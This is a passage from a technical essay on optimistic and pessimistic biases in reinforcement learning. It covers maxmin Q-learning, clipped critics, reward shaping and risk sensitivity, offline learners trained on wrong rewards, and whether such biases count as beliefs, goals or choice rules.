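- Q-learning uses the highest estimate in state B as the value of going there, so it tends to overestimate.
- Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates. It picks the best-looking action with one set and takes that action's value from the other, so a lucky run in one set does not inflate the result. On average the result is never too high, but it can be too low.
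- Maxmin Q-learning, their own method, keeps N sets, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then uses the highest of these.

The results are averages over 5,000 runs. When the noisy branch was good, Q-learning found the best policy fastest and double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When the branch was bad, all three methods found the best policy. Double Q-learning found it fastest, followed by maxmin Q-learning with a large N.

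Lan and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An agent that overestimates the value of state B visits it more often, which helps if B is good and wastes time if B is bad.

Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced Q-learning*, give a second reason, which does not depend on exploration. Each update moves an estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target. If the targets are always too high by e, then after m updates

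remaining shortfall = (1 − α)^m × initial shortfall − (1 − (1 − α)^m) × e.

Suppose the true value is 0.1, the estimate starts at 0 and the step size α is 0.01. After 50 updates, the estimate is still 0.061 too low if the targets are accurate, but only 0.041 too low if the targets are 0.05 too high. If the true value is −0.1, the same overestimate slows learning. The benefit is temporary, because with enough updates the estimate ends up 0.05 too high.

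On this account, the best bias depends partly on where the estimates start. An agent that started every estimate at 1 would learn a true value of 0.1 faster from targets that were too low.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Maxmin Q-learning lets the designer set the bias by choosing N. Suppose a state has M equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −τ and τ. Lan and colleagues prove that the average error in the target is

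γτ × (1 − 2t), where t = [M × (M − 1) × … × 1] / [(M + 1/N) × (M − 1 + 1/N) × … × (1 + 1/N)].

The table gives this error as a multiple of γτ.

| Actions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.44 |

With N = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and the 0.60 for four actions is the overestimate from the earlier example of how errors spread. The target rises with the number of actions, because the method takes the highest value among them, and falls as N grows, because each value is the lowest of N estimates. The two effects nearly cancel at N = 2 for two actions and at N = 4 for eight actions.

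The formula depends on the actions being equally good. If one of the eight is so much better that errors can't change the ranking, taking the highest estimate no longer adds upward bias. With four estimates, the error is then −0.60 instead of −0.06. So the right N can differ between states in the same task, and the agent would need to know the true values to choose it.

More estimates also mean less data for each. If N estimates share the data equally, the lowest one has 12N²/((N + 1)²(N + 2)) times the variance of a single estimate based on all the data, according to Lan and colleagues' formulas. This ratio is 1.28 for N = 4 and falls below 1 only when N is at least 8. With eight equally good actions, using four estimates removes most of the bias but increases the variance by 28%.

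In tests on seven simple games, a neural-network version did as well as or better than the alternatives, with N tuned for each game. On two of the games, a larger N slowed learning at first but led to a better final score, so the best amount of bias may also depend on how long the agent has to learn.

### Setting the bias during training

Many algorithms for controlling simulated robots combine a critic, which is a network that estimates the value of actions, with an actor, which is the policy. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimated values, which leads to the usual overestimates. In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues proposed training two critics and building the targets from the lower of their estimates. This method, called clipped double Q-learning, became standard.

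Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared an optimistic and a pessimistic version of one such algorithm. The optimist did better on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and the pessimist did better on Hopper, a one-legged jumper. They therefore let the agent choose between the two as it trains. Its estimate is

average of the critics' estimates + β × their spread,

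where a negative β makes it pessimistic. If the critics' estimates are 10 and 14, for example, β = 0 gives 12 and β = −1/√2 gives 10, the lower of the two.

A bandit algorithm chooses β, the degree of optimism. Each arm is a possible value of β, and the reward for choosing it is the change in the agent's score from one episode to the next. Across a series of control tasks, this method did better than methods with a fixed degree of optimism.

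However, the score is a slow and noisy signal. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) estimates the bias directly and adjusts the penalty to cancel it. The penalty is β times the average gap between the critics' estimates, so with two critics, β = 0.5 again gives the lower estimate.

To set β, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate of each recorded action's value with a target, which is the reward received plus the penalised value of what the actor would do next. The actor exploits the critic's errors, but it can't influence actions already recorded, so the method assumes that the critic's estimates for these are right on average. The algorithm raises β if the targets tend to be higher than the estimates and reduces it if they tend to be lower.

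Cetin and Celiktutan tested this on five simulated robots, with five runs each. After 100,000 steps, their agent scored 5,155 on Humanoid, the most complex robot, while the best of three other agents scored 1,460. On HalfCheetah the scores were 9,685 and 9,501, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The learned β tended towards a different level for each robot, about 0.34 for Walker2d, 0.53 for Ant and 0.86 for Humanoid. Agents with β fixed at these levels from the start did almost as well as the adaptive agent on Walker2d and Humanoid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right level for the task, and less from changing it during training. But a designer with a new robot would not know that level in advance.

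They also ran their own algorithm with Moskovitz and colleagues' bandit, which chose between no penalty and a large one. The bandit did as well as the learned penalty on Humanoid, where it soon settled on the large penalty, but much worse on Walker2d and Ant, which needed a penalty between the two. On three tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, the average score was 545 with the lower of two critics, 583 with the bandit and 635 with the learned penalty.

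The penalty is learned so as to bring the bias to zero, so it is pessimistic only in that it removes an overestimate. Cetin and Celiktutan add optimism separately, by applying a smaller penalty when they train the actor and phasing out the difference. The actor can then explore optimistically without inflating the critic's targets. On 12 image-based tasks, adding optimism raised the average score from 720 to 744, compared with 671 for using the lower of two critics' estimates.

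The method's main weakness is its assumption that the critic doesn't also overrate recorded actions. If it does, the comparison misses part of the bias. In tests with different starting values of β, the agent still outperformed one with a fixed penalty, but β adjusted slowly when it started far from the right level.

Another approach is to run many degrees of bias at once. Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, took the idea from studies of dopamine neurons, some of which respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. DROP trains a group of value estimates that differ in the same way. For a surprise δ, meaning the gap between the target and the current estimate, an optimistic member moves in proportion to

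(e^(βδ) − 1)/β.

With β = 1, a good surprise of 1 counts as 1.72, while a bad surprise of the same size counts as 0.63. Pessimistic members reverse this weighting, and the policy learns from the median of the adjusted surprises.

DROP learned all of Kobayashi's benchmark tasks, while an earlier model with simpler lopsided updates was unstable. But each member's bias comes from surprise, not from lack of data. An optimistic member would still overrate a gamble after a million tries, because the gamble would keep producing surprises.

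### Is underestimation still needed?

The standard online algorithms underestimate values, even though optimism may help exploration. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that overestimates do little harm to exploration but can make a network's parameters grow out of control, after which the network loses its ability to learn. If so, pessimism serves mainly to keep training stable, and another way of stabilising the network might replace it.

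One candidate is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes how this limits the values a critic can produce, even for actions unlike any in the data. The critic's estimates for such actions can still be wrong, but they are unlikely to be far higher than its estimates for the actions in the data. *A Tutorial* also mentions occasionally resetting parts of the network.

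Other recent results favour keeping the lower estimate. *ADDQ* (2025) adapts the correction for overestimation to each state and action. On simulated robots, this improved algorithms that used a single critic or double Q-learning, but clipped double Q-learning still performed far better than all of them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trains an agent against an adversary and deliberately keeps the lower of two estimates for its conservative bias.

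Removing an underestimate does not necessarily improve performance either. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), researchers gave soft actor-critic a smaller actor network, which made its critics underestimate. They tried five remedies, including layer normalisation and resets. Many reduced the underestimation but did little for the agent's score.

Taking the lower of two estimates is therefore still a good default in online deep learning. These results don't show that it is necessary, because they compare particular algorithms on a limited set of simulated tasks.

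### When a lower bound is too high

All these methods need an estimate of the agent's uncertainty, and most use disagreement between networks as the measure. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that a common way of doing this can produce optimistic estimates when pessimistic ones were intended.

The common method is to train every network in a group on the same pessimistic target, which is the reward plus γ times a lower bound on the value of the next state, such as the networks' average estimate minus their standard deviation. The penalty lowers every target, but lowering the target for one state and action can raise the estimate for another, because a network also uses its targets to estimate values elsewhere.

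A penalty for uncertainty can raise some estimates. Suppose an agent has tried doses of 1 and 2 mg, both worth 5, and fits a straight line through them to estimate the value of no dose. The line is flat and gives 5. If the penalty lowers the target at 2 mg to 4, the line slopes downward and the estimate for no dose rises to 6.

As a remedy, Ghasemipour and colleagues give each network its own target, based on its own estimates, and measure the networks' disagreement only at the end. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the lower bound never exceeds the networks' average. That average may still be too high if the networks share the same error.

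They proved the result for extremely wide networks and checked it in 1,000 simulations with linear models and small random datasets. In 221 of these, shared targets raised at least one estimate above what it would have been with no penalty.

The problem also appeared in practice on D4RL's running and hopping robots, where four networks with shared targets based on the standard deviation did worse than a single network with no uncertainty penalty. Using the lowest of four estimates as a shared target worked as well as giving each network its own target, but with 64 networks, the shared target did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

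The difference was largest in mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of many recorded routes to reach a goal. Both kinds of shared target failed completely there. With separate targets and 64 networks, the agent scored 73 and 71 on two datasets from the largest maze, compared with 40 and 48 for the best earlier method listed. Switching between shared and separate targets changed only two lines of code.

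Training separate networks takes a lot of computation. Versions that share most of their parts need less, but they were unreliable in the mazes. Disagreement between networks is also of little use if the data contain only expert behaviour, because none of the networks were trained on the results of bad actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues added a penalty like CQL's for such cases.

Optimism also needs accurate estimates of uncertainty. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimistic agent has to overestimate the true values, but not by so much that its estimates become inaccurate. They found that estimation error did much more harm with deep networks than with tables of values. Once they reduced this error, optimistic agents matched the best existing methods on control tasks.

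### Biases that offset another flaw

A bias can also offset a flaw somewhere else in the system.

Suppose two robots are learning to lift a table. They get 10 if both lift, −10 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Early in training, each robot tries actions roughly at random and lifts only 20% of the time. Its partner then averages 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 by lifting and −2 by waiting. Both robots learn to wait, which makes lifting look even worse. Lifting is the better choice only if the other robot lifts more than a third of the time.

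The estimate of −6 is accurate given how the partner behaves now, but it doesn't reflect what the pair could achieve. One remedy is for each robot to learn more from good results than from bad ones, as if its partner were going to improve. In the extreme case, a robot never lowers an estimate, so after one successful lift it values lifting at 10 and keeps trying.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, apply this idea to methods that adjust the policy directly. These methods normally make an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Zhao and colleagues ignore the worse-than-expected results. Their agents beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 cooperative tasks and matched them on the rest.

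When they tried an optimistic form of deep Q-learning instead, it increased the usual overestimation and did not help. They left tasks with random rewards for future work. These tasks are difficult because an agent that ignores bad results cannot tell whether they came from a clumsy partner or a bad bet. Ignoring failures keeps the agent trying to lift the table, but it would also make the agent overrate a lottery ticket.

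People seem to have a bias in the other direction. In *Why so gloomy?* (2018), Guo and Yu asked 107 students to play 200 short bandit games, presented as ice fishing. Each game had four holes and 15 attempts. The holes' average success rate was 67% in rich lakes and 33% in poor ones. Players first saw a sample of catches from each lake.

After each game, 32 of the players estimated the success rate of any hole they had not tried. Their estimates were significantly too low in three of the four kinds of lake. Even so, the players caught only slightly less than an ideal player would have.

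The model that best predicted the players' choices had two other flaws. It assumed that a hole's success rate changed every three or four attempts, although the rates were fixed. It also chose holes at random, with probability proportional to a power of each hole's estimated rate, instead of planning ahead.

A low estimate for untried holes makes up for some of this. Suppose one hole has an estimated rate of 0.8 and the power is 5. The rule stays with that hole only 45% of the time if the player rates the other three at 0.67, but 91% of the time if the player rates them at 0.4. The abstract of a later NeurIPS talk, *Features or Bugs*, notes that near-optimal play never involves leaving a hole straight after a win.

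In Guo and Yu's simulations, an ideal planner did best with accurate expectations. A player who chose by the random rule did best with expectations that were too low, and one who also assumed that the rates were changing needed even lower ones. With the right low expectation, that assumption barely hurt the player's performance.

This shows that pessimism would be useful, but not that people are pessimistic for that reason. The players would have earned more with even lower expectations, and Guo and Yu suggest that their actual expectations may be a compromise between earnings and accuracy. The players' estimates also barely differed between rich and poor lakes, so some of the error may come from ignoring what they were told about each lake.

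Two opposite biases can also cancel completely. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* (Kasa, 2012) models an economic agent who wants to raise a quantity to a target b. The quantity equals the agent's effort u plus a random shock that averages zero. The agent's loss is half of u² plus half of the squared distance between the quantity and the target, so the best effort with accurate beliefs is b/2.

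This agent enjoys being hopeful, so it leans towards believing that the shock will help. It also distrusts its model, so like a robust planner it guards against a shock that will hurt. Each belief carries a penalty for departing from the accurate model, θ₁ for the fearful one and θ₂ for the hopeful one, and a higher penalty means a weaker bias. The agent's effort is then

u = b / (2 + 1/θ₂ − 1/θ₁).

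With a target of 10 and both penalties at 2, the hopeful belief shifts the expected shock by +2.5 and the fearful one by −2.5. The agent therefore expects a shock of zero and chooses an effort of 5, the same as it would with neither bias. Kasa acknowledges that the match is exact only when the penalties are equal. If θ₁ were 4 instead of 2, the effort would be 4.4.

Correcting only one of the two biases would make this agent worse off. Without the fear, its effort would fall to 4 and its expected payoff would drop by 1. Without the hope, its effort would rise to 6.7 and its expected payoff would drop by 2.8.

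## Is the bias in the agent's beliefs, its goals or its rule for choosing?

Someone who saw Kasa's agent choose an effort of 5 would conclude that it had accurate beliefs, although it has a hopeful bias and a fearful one that happen to cancel. Learning algorithms raise the same difficulty. When an agent keeps trying a machine that has paid nothing, there are at least three ways to describe it:

- It has a false belief. It thinks the machine pays more than the evidence suggests.
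- It has a changed goal. It wants coins, but it also values trying unfamiliar machines.
- It has an honest belief and an ordinary goal, but an unusual rule for choosing, such as going by the top of each machine's plausible range.

A pessimistic agent's bias can also lie in its beliefs, its goals or its rule for choosing. The difference matters to anyone who uses the agent's estimates for another purpose. A false belief produces bad forecasts, a changed goal may persist after the agent has gathered the evidence, and a designer can replace a rule for choosing without retraining anything.

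The first description fails for UCB1, because nobody could believe that machine B's impossible score of 1.58 was its average payout. It is true, though not very informative, that B pays at most 1.58 on average. A's score also rose while the agent was pulling only B and had no new evidence about A. This would make very little sense if the score were a belief about A's payout, but it makes sense as part of a rule for scheduling pulls.

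Most cases are less clear, because the altered figures are usually possible values and agents that work differently inside can make the same choices.

### Raised estimates or extra rewards

The gambler who credited each machine with five imaginary wins rated A at 0.67 and B at 0.71, and so tried B. Suppose a second gambler credits each machine with five imaginary blanks, and dislikes each real pull as much as losing 1 coin. A has 5 wins from 10 real pulls, so its rating is −5 over 15 pulls, or −0.33. B has no wins from 2 real pulls, so its rating is −2 over 7, or −0.29. This gambler also tries B. The second gambler's ratings are always exactly 1 lower than the first's, so the two will always choose the same machine, even though the first overrates the machines while the second has a low opinion of them and dislikes pulling levers.

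Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proves the general result for Q-learning. Shaping means giving a learner extra rewards to guide it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proposed extra rewards of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Wiewiora compares a learner that starts with estimates Q and gets these extra rewards with a learner that starts with Q + Φ and gets none. After a reward r, each moves its estimate in proportion to an error:

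- with shaping, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a);
- with raised estimates, r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can come outside the maximum, which shows that the two errors are identical. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at Φ and the same argument applies at the next step.

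Suppose γ is 0.9, the first learner's Q-values all start at 0, and Φ is 0 at an entrance and 10 in the room beyond. On entering the room, the first learner gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The second gets no extra reward, but it already values the room at 10, which discounts to 9 at the entrance, so both learners have an error of 9.

The two learners also act alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of greedy and ε-greedy rules, and of softmax, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value.

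The extra rewards do not change which policy is best. Along any endless path they cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. Shaping is therefore an unusual change of goal, because it affects how the agent learns but not what it should end up doing. The effect on learning can be large. Wiewiora warns that initial estimates below the true values can make the time to first reach a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a badly chosen Φ can do the same.

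*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the two biases interacting on a 25-by-25 grid, with Φ set to the true best value of each square. The best actions then have a shaped value of 0, and all other actions have negative values. A learner whose estimates start at 0 overrates every bad action and has to try those actions to correct its estimates. If the estimates start slightly below 0, the learner can stop exploring as soon as it tries a best action, because that action's estimate rises above the rest.

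*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict". The proof needs a table of estimates that the designer can set state by state, which a neural network does not directly provide. It also covers only optimism that raises every action in a state equally, so it does not apply to UCB1's bonus, which differs between arms. But bonuses of that kind are ambiguous for a simpler reason. UCB-VI adds together a reward, a bonus and the expected value of the next state, and the sum is the same whether the bonus is treated as part of the reward, as a liking for novelty, or as part of the estimate, as an exaggeration.

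### Risk aversion or a hostile world

Pessimism has a similar double. A risk-averse agent can know the odds exactly and still turn down a gamble with a good average, because it minds large losses more than it enjoys large gains. In one standard version, which *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1972, the agent values a gamble V at

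−(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βV)),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. This looks like a matter of taste. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that risk-sensitive planning involves no adversary and no set of plausible models.

Yet a formula in the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that this value always equals

min over q of [average of V under q + KL(q, p)/β].

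Here p is the accurate distribution, and q is the distribution an adversary puts in its place. The Kullback-Leibler term penalizes the adversary by adding more to the agent's objective the further q diverges from p. The adversary's best q multiplies each outcome's probability under p by e^(−βV) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The risky action from the robust planning example yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e^(−1) = 0.33 for success and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for failure. After rescaling, the probability of failure in the adversary's model is 0.69 instead of 0.1. The action averages −10.7 under that model, and adding the adversary's penalty of 10.0 for changing the probabilities gives −0.7. The risk-averse formula gives −0.7 directly, so the agent prefers a safe 5 under either calculation.

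So the agent might know that the action fails one time in ten and dislike the risk, or it might plan as if it failed more than two times in three. The second description does not amount to an ordinary false belief, for two reasons. An agent that simply believed in a failure rate of 0.69 would value the gamble at −10.7, with no fee, and would accept a certain loss of 5 to avoid it. The risk-averse agent would take the gamble instead. And the adversary's probability depends on which bet the agent is assessing, even when all the bets are about the same event:

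| If the event is a success | If it is a failure | Implied chance of failure | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | 69% | −0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 23% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10% | 5.0 |
| −20 | 10 | 0.6% | −19.0 |

A person's estimate of an event's probability should not change from 69% to below 1% depending on which side of a bet they are offered.

In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) extend the equivalence to decisions over many steps. For a broad class of risk attitudes, they prove that a risk-sensitive agent and a robust planner with a matching penalty on alternative models assign the same value to every policy and every action. The worst-case model again depends on the state and the action being assessed. Ordinary robust planning is the special case in which the penalty is zero for plausible models and infinite for all others, so it too can be described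 as an attitude to risk.

Richer evidence can sometimes distinguish an agent that dislikes risk from one that doubts its models. Suppose a bet pays 10 coins if a ball drawn from an urn is red. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture that the agent's best guess also puts at half and half. With β = 0.1, an agent that dislikes risk itself values both bets at 3.8 coins. An agent that doubts only its models values the first at 5.0 and the second at 3.8. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) gives axioms for the rule with a fee and shows that its parameters can be measured from observed choices. As data accumulate, a robust planner can also shrink its set of models and start accepting the gamble, while a risk-averse agent keeps refusing it.

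### Worst-case rules and hidden priors

The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed a general theory of decisions in the 1940s, found a third equivalence. Under standard conditions, such as when there are finitely many worlds and actions and the agent may choose at random, a worst-case rule also maximises expected reward for some prior over the worlds. This is the least favourable prior, under which the best response earns least.

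For example, a patient has one of two strains of an illness. Drug A gives 10 extra healthy days against strain 1 and none against strain 2. Drug B gives 4 and 6. A doctor who plans for the worst gives drug A one time in six and drug B otherwise, because this averages 5 days whichever strain it is, and no other policy guarantees as much. A doctor with an ordinary goal who thinks the strains equally likely expects 5 days from either drug, so may prescribe in exactly the same way.

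Robust planning differs from ordinary planning with an unusual prior because the prior it implies changes with the stakes. If drug A gave 20 days against strain 1 instead of 10, the least favourable chance of strain 1 would drop from 50% to 27%, although a drug's benefits are no evidence about which strain the patient has. Kasa's fearful agent shows the same pattern. With a penalty of 2, it plans for a shock of −3.3 when its target is 10 and +3.3 when its target is −10, whereas a real belief about the shock would not change sign with the target. Some Bayesians still see no difference between the two kinds of planning. Kasa attributes an argument of this kind to the economist Christopher Sims, who holds that picking the worst model is just a weighted average with all the weight on one model.

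The prior also explains less than the worst-case rule does. The doctor who assigns even odds is indifferent between the drugs, and so has no reason to give drug A exactly one time in six. Only the worst-case rule requires that frequency.

### How little behaviour can settle

These are cases of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Even an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and its environment perfectly cannot work out the reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

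One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. They argue that it usually is not, because three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- the agent wants nothing and just follows this policy;
- the agent greedily wants to do exactly what it does;
- the agent wants the reverse and always picks the worst action by its own lights.

A sensible account, with real goals and particular biases, takes longer to state than these. It also has a counterpart of about the same length in which both the goal and the planner are reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because behaviour alone is not enough to infer it.

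They were writing about people. With software, an observer can also read the code to see which numbers it stores, what changes them and what uses them. Designers know what reward they gave the learner, so they can replace that reward and see what happens.

### Learners that do well with the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the recorded rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained agents on the altered data with five offline learning algorithms and scored them by the true reward. Including tuning runs, they trained about 16,000 agents.

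The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten runs, on the same scale as the CQL results. ATAC trains a policy against a critic that searches for unfavourable values consistent with the data.

| Robot and source of the data | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
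| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, a learner rewarded for the opposite of hopping forward hopped better than one given the right reward, and far better than a policy that copied the data. On the last dataset, the learner did much worse with wrong rewards than a policy that simply copied the data.

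A small grid world shows why this can happen. The true reward was +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues reached the key when trained on each of three wrong rewards, while copying the recorded actions failed. The pessimistic learner assumed the worst about whatever came after a recording stopped, so it preferred paths on which the recording never stopped, and those led to the key.

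Suppose every recorded step has a reward of 0, the learner counts each step outside the data as −2, and γ is 0.9. Leaving the data at once is worth −20, leaving after ten steps is worth about −7, and never leaving is worth 0. Even if the reversed reward gives every recorded step a reward of −1, never leaving is worth −10, which is still better than leaving at once.

### The theorem and what it needs from the data

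Li and colleagues prove that this works under two main conditions, provided the data cover the best policy. First, the learner must be pessimistic enough to do nearly as well as any policy that stays within the data. This must hold under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards, including functions that impose large penalties outside the data.

It follows that the learner rarely leaves the data. Suppose its shortfall is at most 1 under all these reward functions, and that leaving the data could gain it at most 10 in recorded reward. One of these functions subtracts a penalty of 100 for each step outside the data. A policy that stays inside incurs no penalty, so the learner's expected penalty can be at most 10 + 1 = 11, which means it spends at most 0.11 steps outside on average. In effect, it maximises the recorded reward under an unstated constraint to stay where the data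 are. Li and colleagues show that several published algorithms meet this condition when their designers make them pessimistic enough.

The second condition concerns the data. Among policies that stay within the data, those that do well by the wrong reward must also be nearly optimal by the true one. Li and colleagues call this a positive bias in the data and give several ways it can arise:

- An expert produced all the data, so the only way to stay inside is to act like the expert.
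- Longer recordings are better ones. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, and in the first dataset in the table its score is almost proportional to how long it lasted.
- The wrong reward differs from the true one only by shaping of the kind that Ng and colleagues proposed, so it ranks all policies the same way.

When both conditions hold, the policy's loss, measured by the true reward, is at most a small amount determined by the data, plus a term that shrinks with more pessimism and more data.

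The failures fit this account. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the agent runs, so the agent can stay within the data without running fast. The hopper data from many stages of training contain many ways to stay upright, and the learner needs the reward to choose among them. Varied data normally help an offline learner but can hurt one whose reward is wrong.

Some details of the experiments make the results less surprising. The researchers chose each learner's degree of pessimism from up to four settings by its score under the true reward, so the true reward did influence the results. They also removed the moments of falling from the hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. With the true reward and the same removal, ATAC scored 88.1 in the first row, which halves the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards. The removal affects other comparisons more.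 On data from a partly trained Walker2d policy, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed.

In 15 tasks with a robot arm, the learners again often matched or beat copying. An arm trained with ATAC succeeded at inserting a peg 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one, compared with 58% for copying. But the researchers had marked each success in the data as an endpoint where the agent could stay forever, which is a strong hint about the task.

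*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that offline learners largely ignore the reward when the data come only from experts, and it therefore includes a learner trained on zero rewards as a baseline. Without this baseline, a good score may show only that the dataset was favourable.

### A goal made out of low estimates

These learners' designers lowered the estimates for unfamiliar states, which had the same effect as adding a penalty for leaving familiar ones. When all rewards are zero, the learners have only that penalty to minimize, so they stay in familiar states even though nobody gave them that goal. This is the strongest case for the second description, in which the bias works as a goal.

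Staying close to the data can be a useful goal. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks and trained ATAC, a pessimistic learner, on the rest. It kept within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on seven. But if the data reflect a prejudice, a pessimistic learner tends to reproduce it, and changing the rewards may not be enough to correct it.

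"Survival instinct" is a loose name for this, though, because the learner avoids gaps in the data, and death matters only if it causes one. The researchers had to delete the falls because the data would otherwise have covered lying on the ground. The goal also changes with the data. If someone adds plenty of records from a new region, the penalty there disappears and the learner can enter it. An agent that really wanted to stay in the original region would stay however much data covered the others.

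### Belief or acceptance

Whether an altered estimate counts as a belief depends on what a belief is. In his 1970 lecture *Deciding to Believe*, Bernard Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth, and that this is why people cannot simply decide to believe something because it would be useful. J. David Velleman refined the idea in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000). People who assume or imagine something also treat it as true in a way, but on his account they believe it only if they treat it as true for the sake of getting the truth right. He allows that a mechanism that regulates an attitude can give it this aim without any conscious intention.

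By this standard, UCB1's sample means can reasonably count as beliefs, since only payouts change them, but its scores can't, because the formula adds a term to each mean to make the agent explore.

Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance, from *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), fits the scores better. Bratman describes a planner with a range of cost estimates for a building project. The planner takes for granted that the cost will be at the top of the range, to avoid running out of money, but would name a lower figure if offered a prize for the closest guess. The planner accepts the high figure for one purpose without believing it. Practical reasons can justify acceptance, and what a person accepts can vary with context, whereas beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts.

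An agent that penalises uncertain options acts much like Bratman's planner. RH-UCRL even uses the top of a range of value estimates to pick its own policy and the bottom of the same range to pick its opponent's. It can't believe both estimates, but it can use each for a different choice.

*What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) argues that people who underestimate their chance of divorce or serious illness are expressing beliefs, though some philosophers say they are only expressing hopes. According to the paper, these people defend their statements and act on them as they would on beliefs, for example by going without health insurance. UCB1 also acts on its scores, so one could object that these are beliefs too.

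Acting on an estimate seems too weak a test of believing it, because Bratman's planner also acts on the high figure without believing it. The better evidence in the human cases is that the same opinion shows up in what people say, what they sign and what they fail to insure. UCB1 uses its scores for a single comparison and then discards them. It would be much more natural to call them beliefs if UCB1 also used them to forecast its earnings or to decide whether the game was worth the entry fee.

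### An honest range and an unusual rule

The third description needs a theory of choice in which an agent can be unsure of the probabilities themselves. Daniel Ellsberg made the best-known case for such a theory in 1961. Many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because preferring the known urn for red implies that red is less than 50% likely in the other urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

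In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic foundation. They weakened a usual axiom of rational choice, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which one the agent prefers. Their version requires this only when the third option has a guaranteed payoff. They also assumed that an agent indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either bet alone. An agent that obeys their axioms chooses as if it had a set of probability distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected value across the set.

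Suppose the set puts the chance of red in the unknown urn between 40% and 60%. If the agent ranks options by their lowest expected value, a bet that pays 1 coin is worth 0.4 on either colour in the unknown urn, while the same bet on the known urn is worth 0.5. The set can be an unbiased summary of the evidence, with all the caution in the rule. UCB1 uses the opposite rule, ranking options by their highest value.

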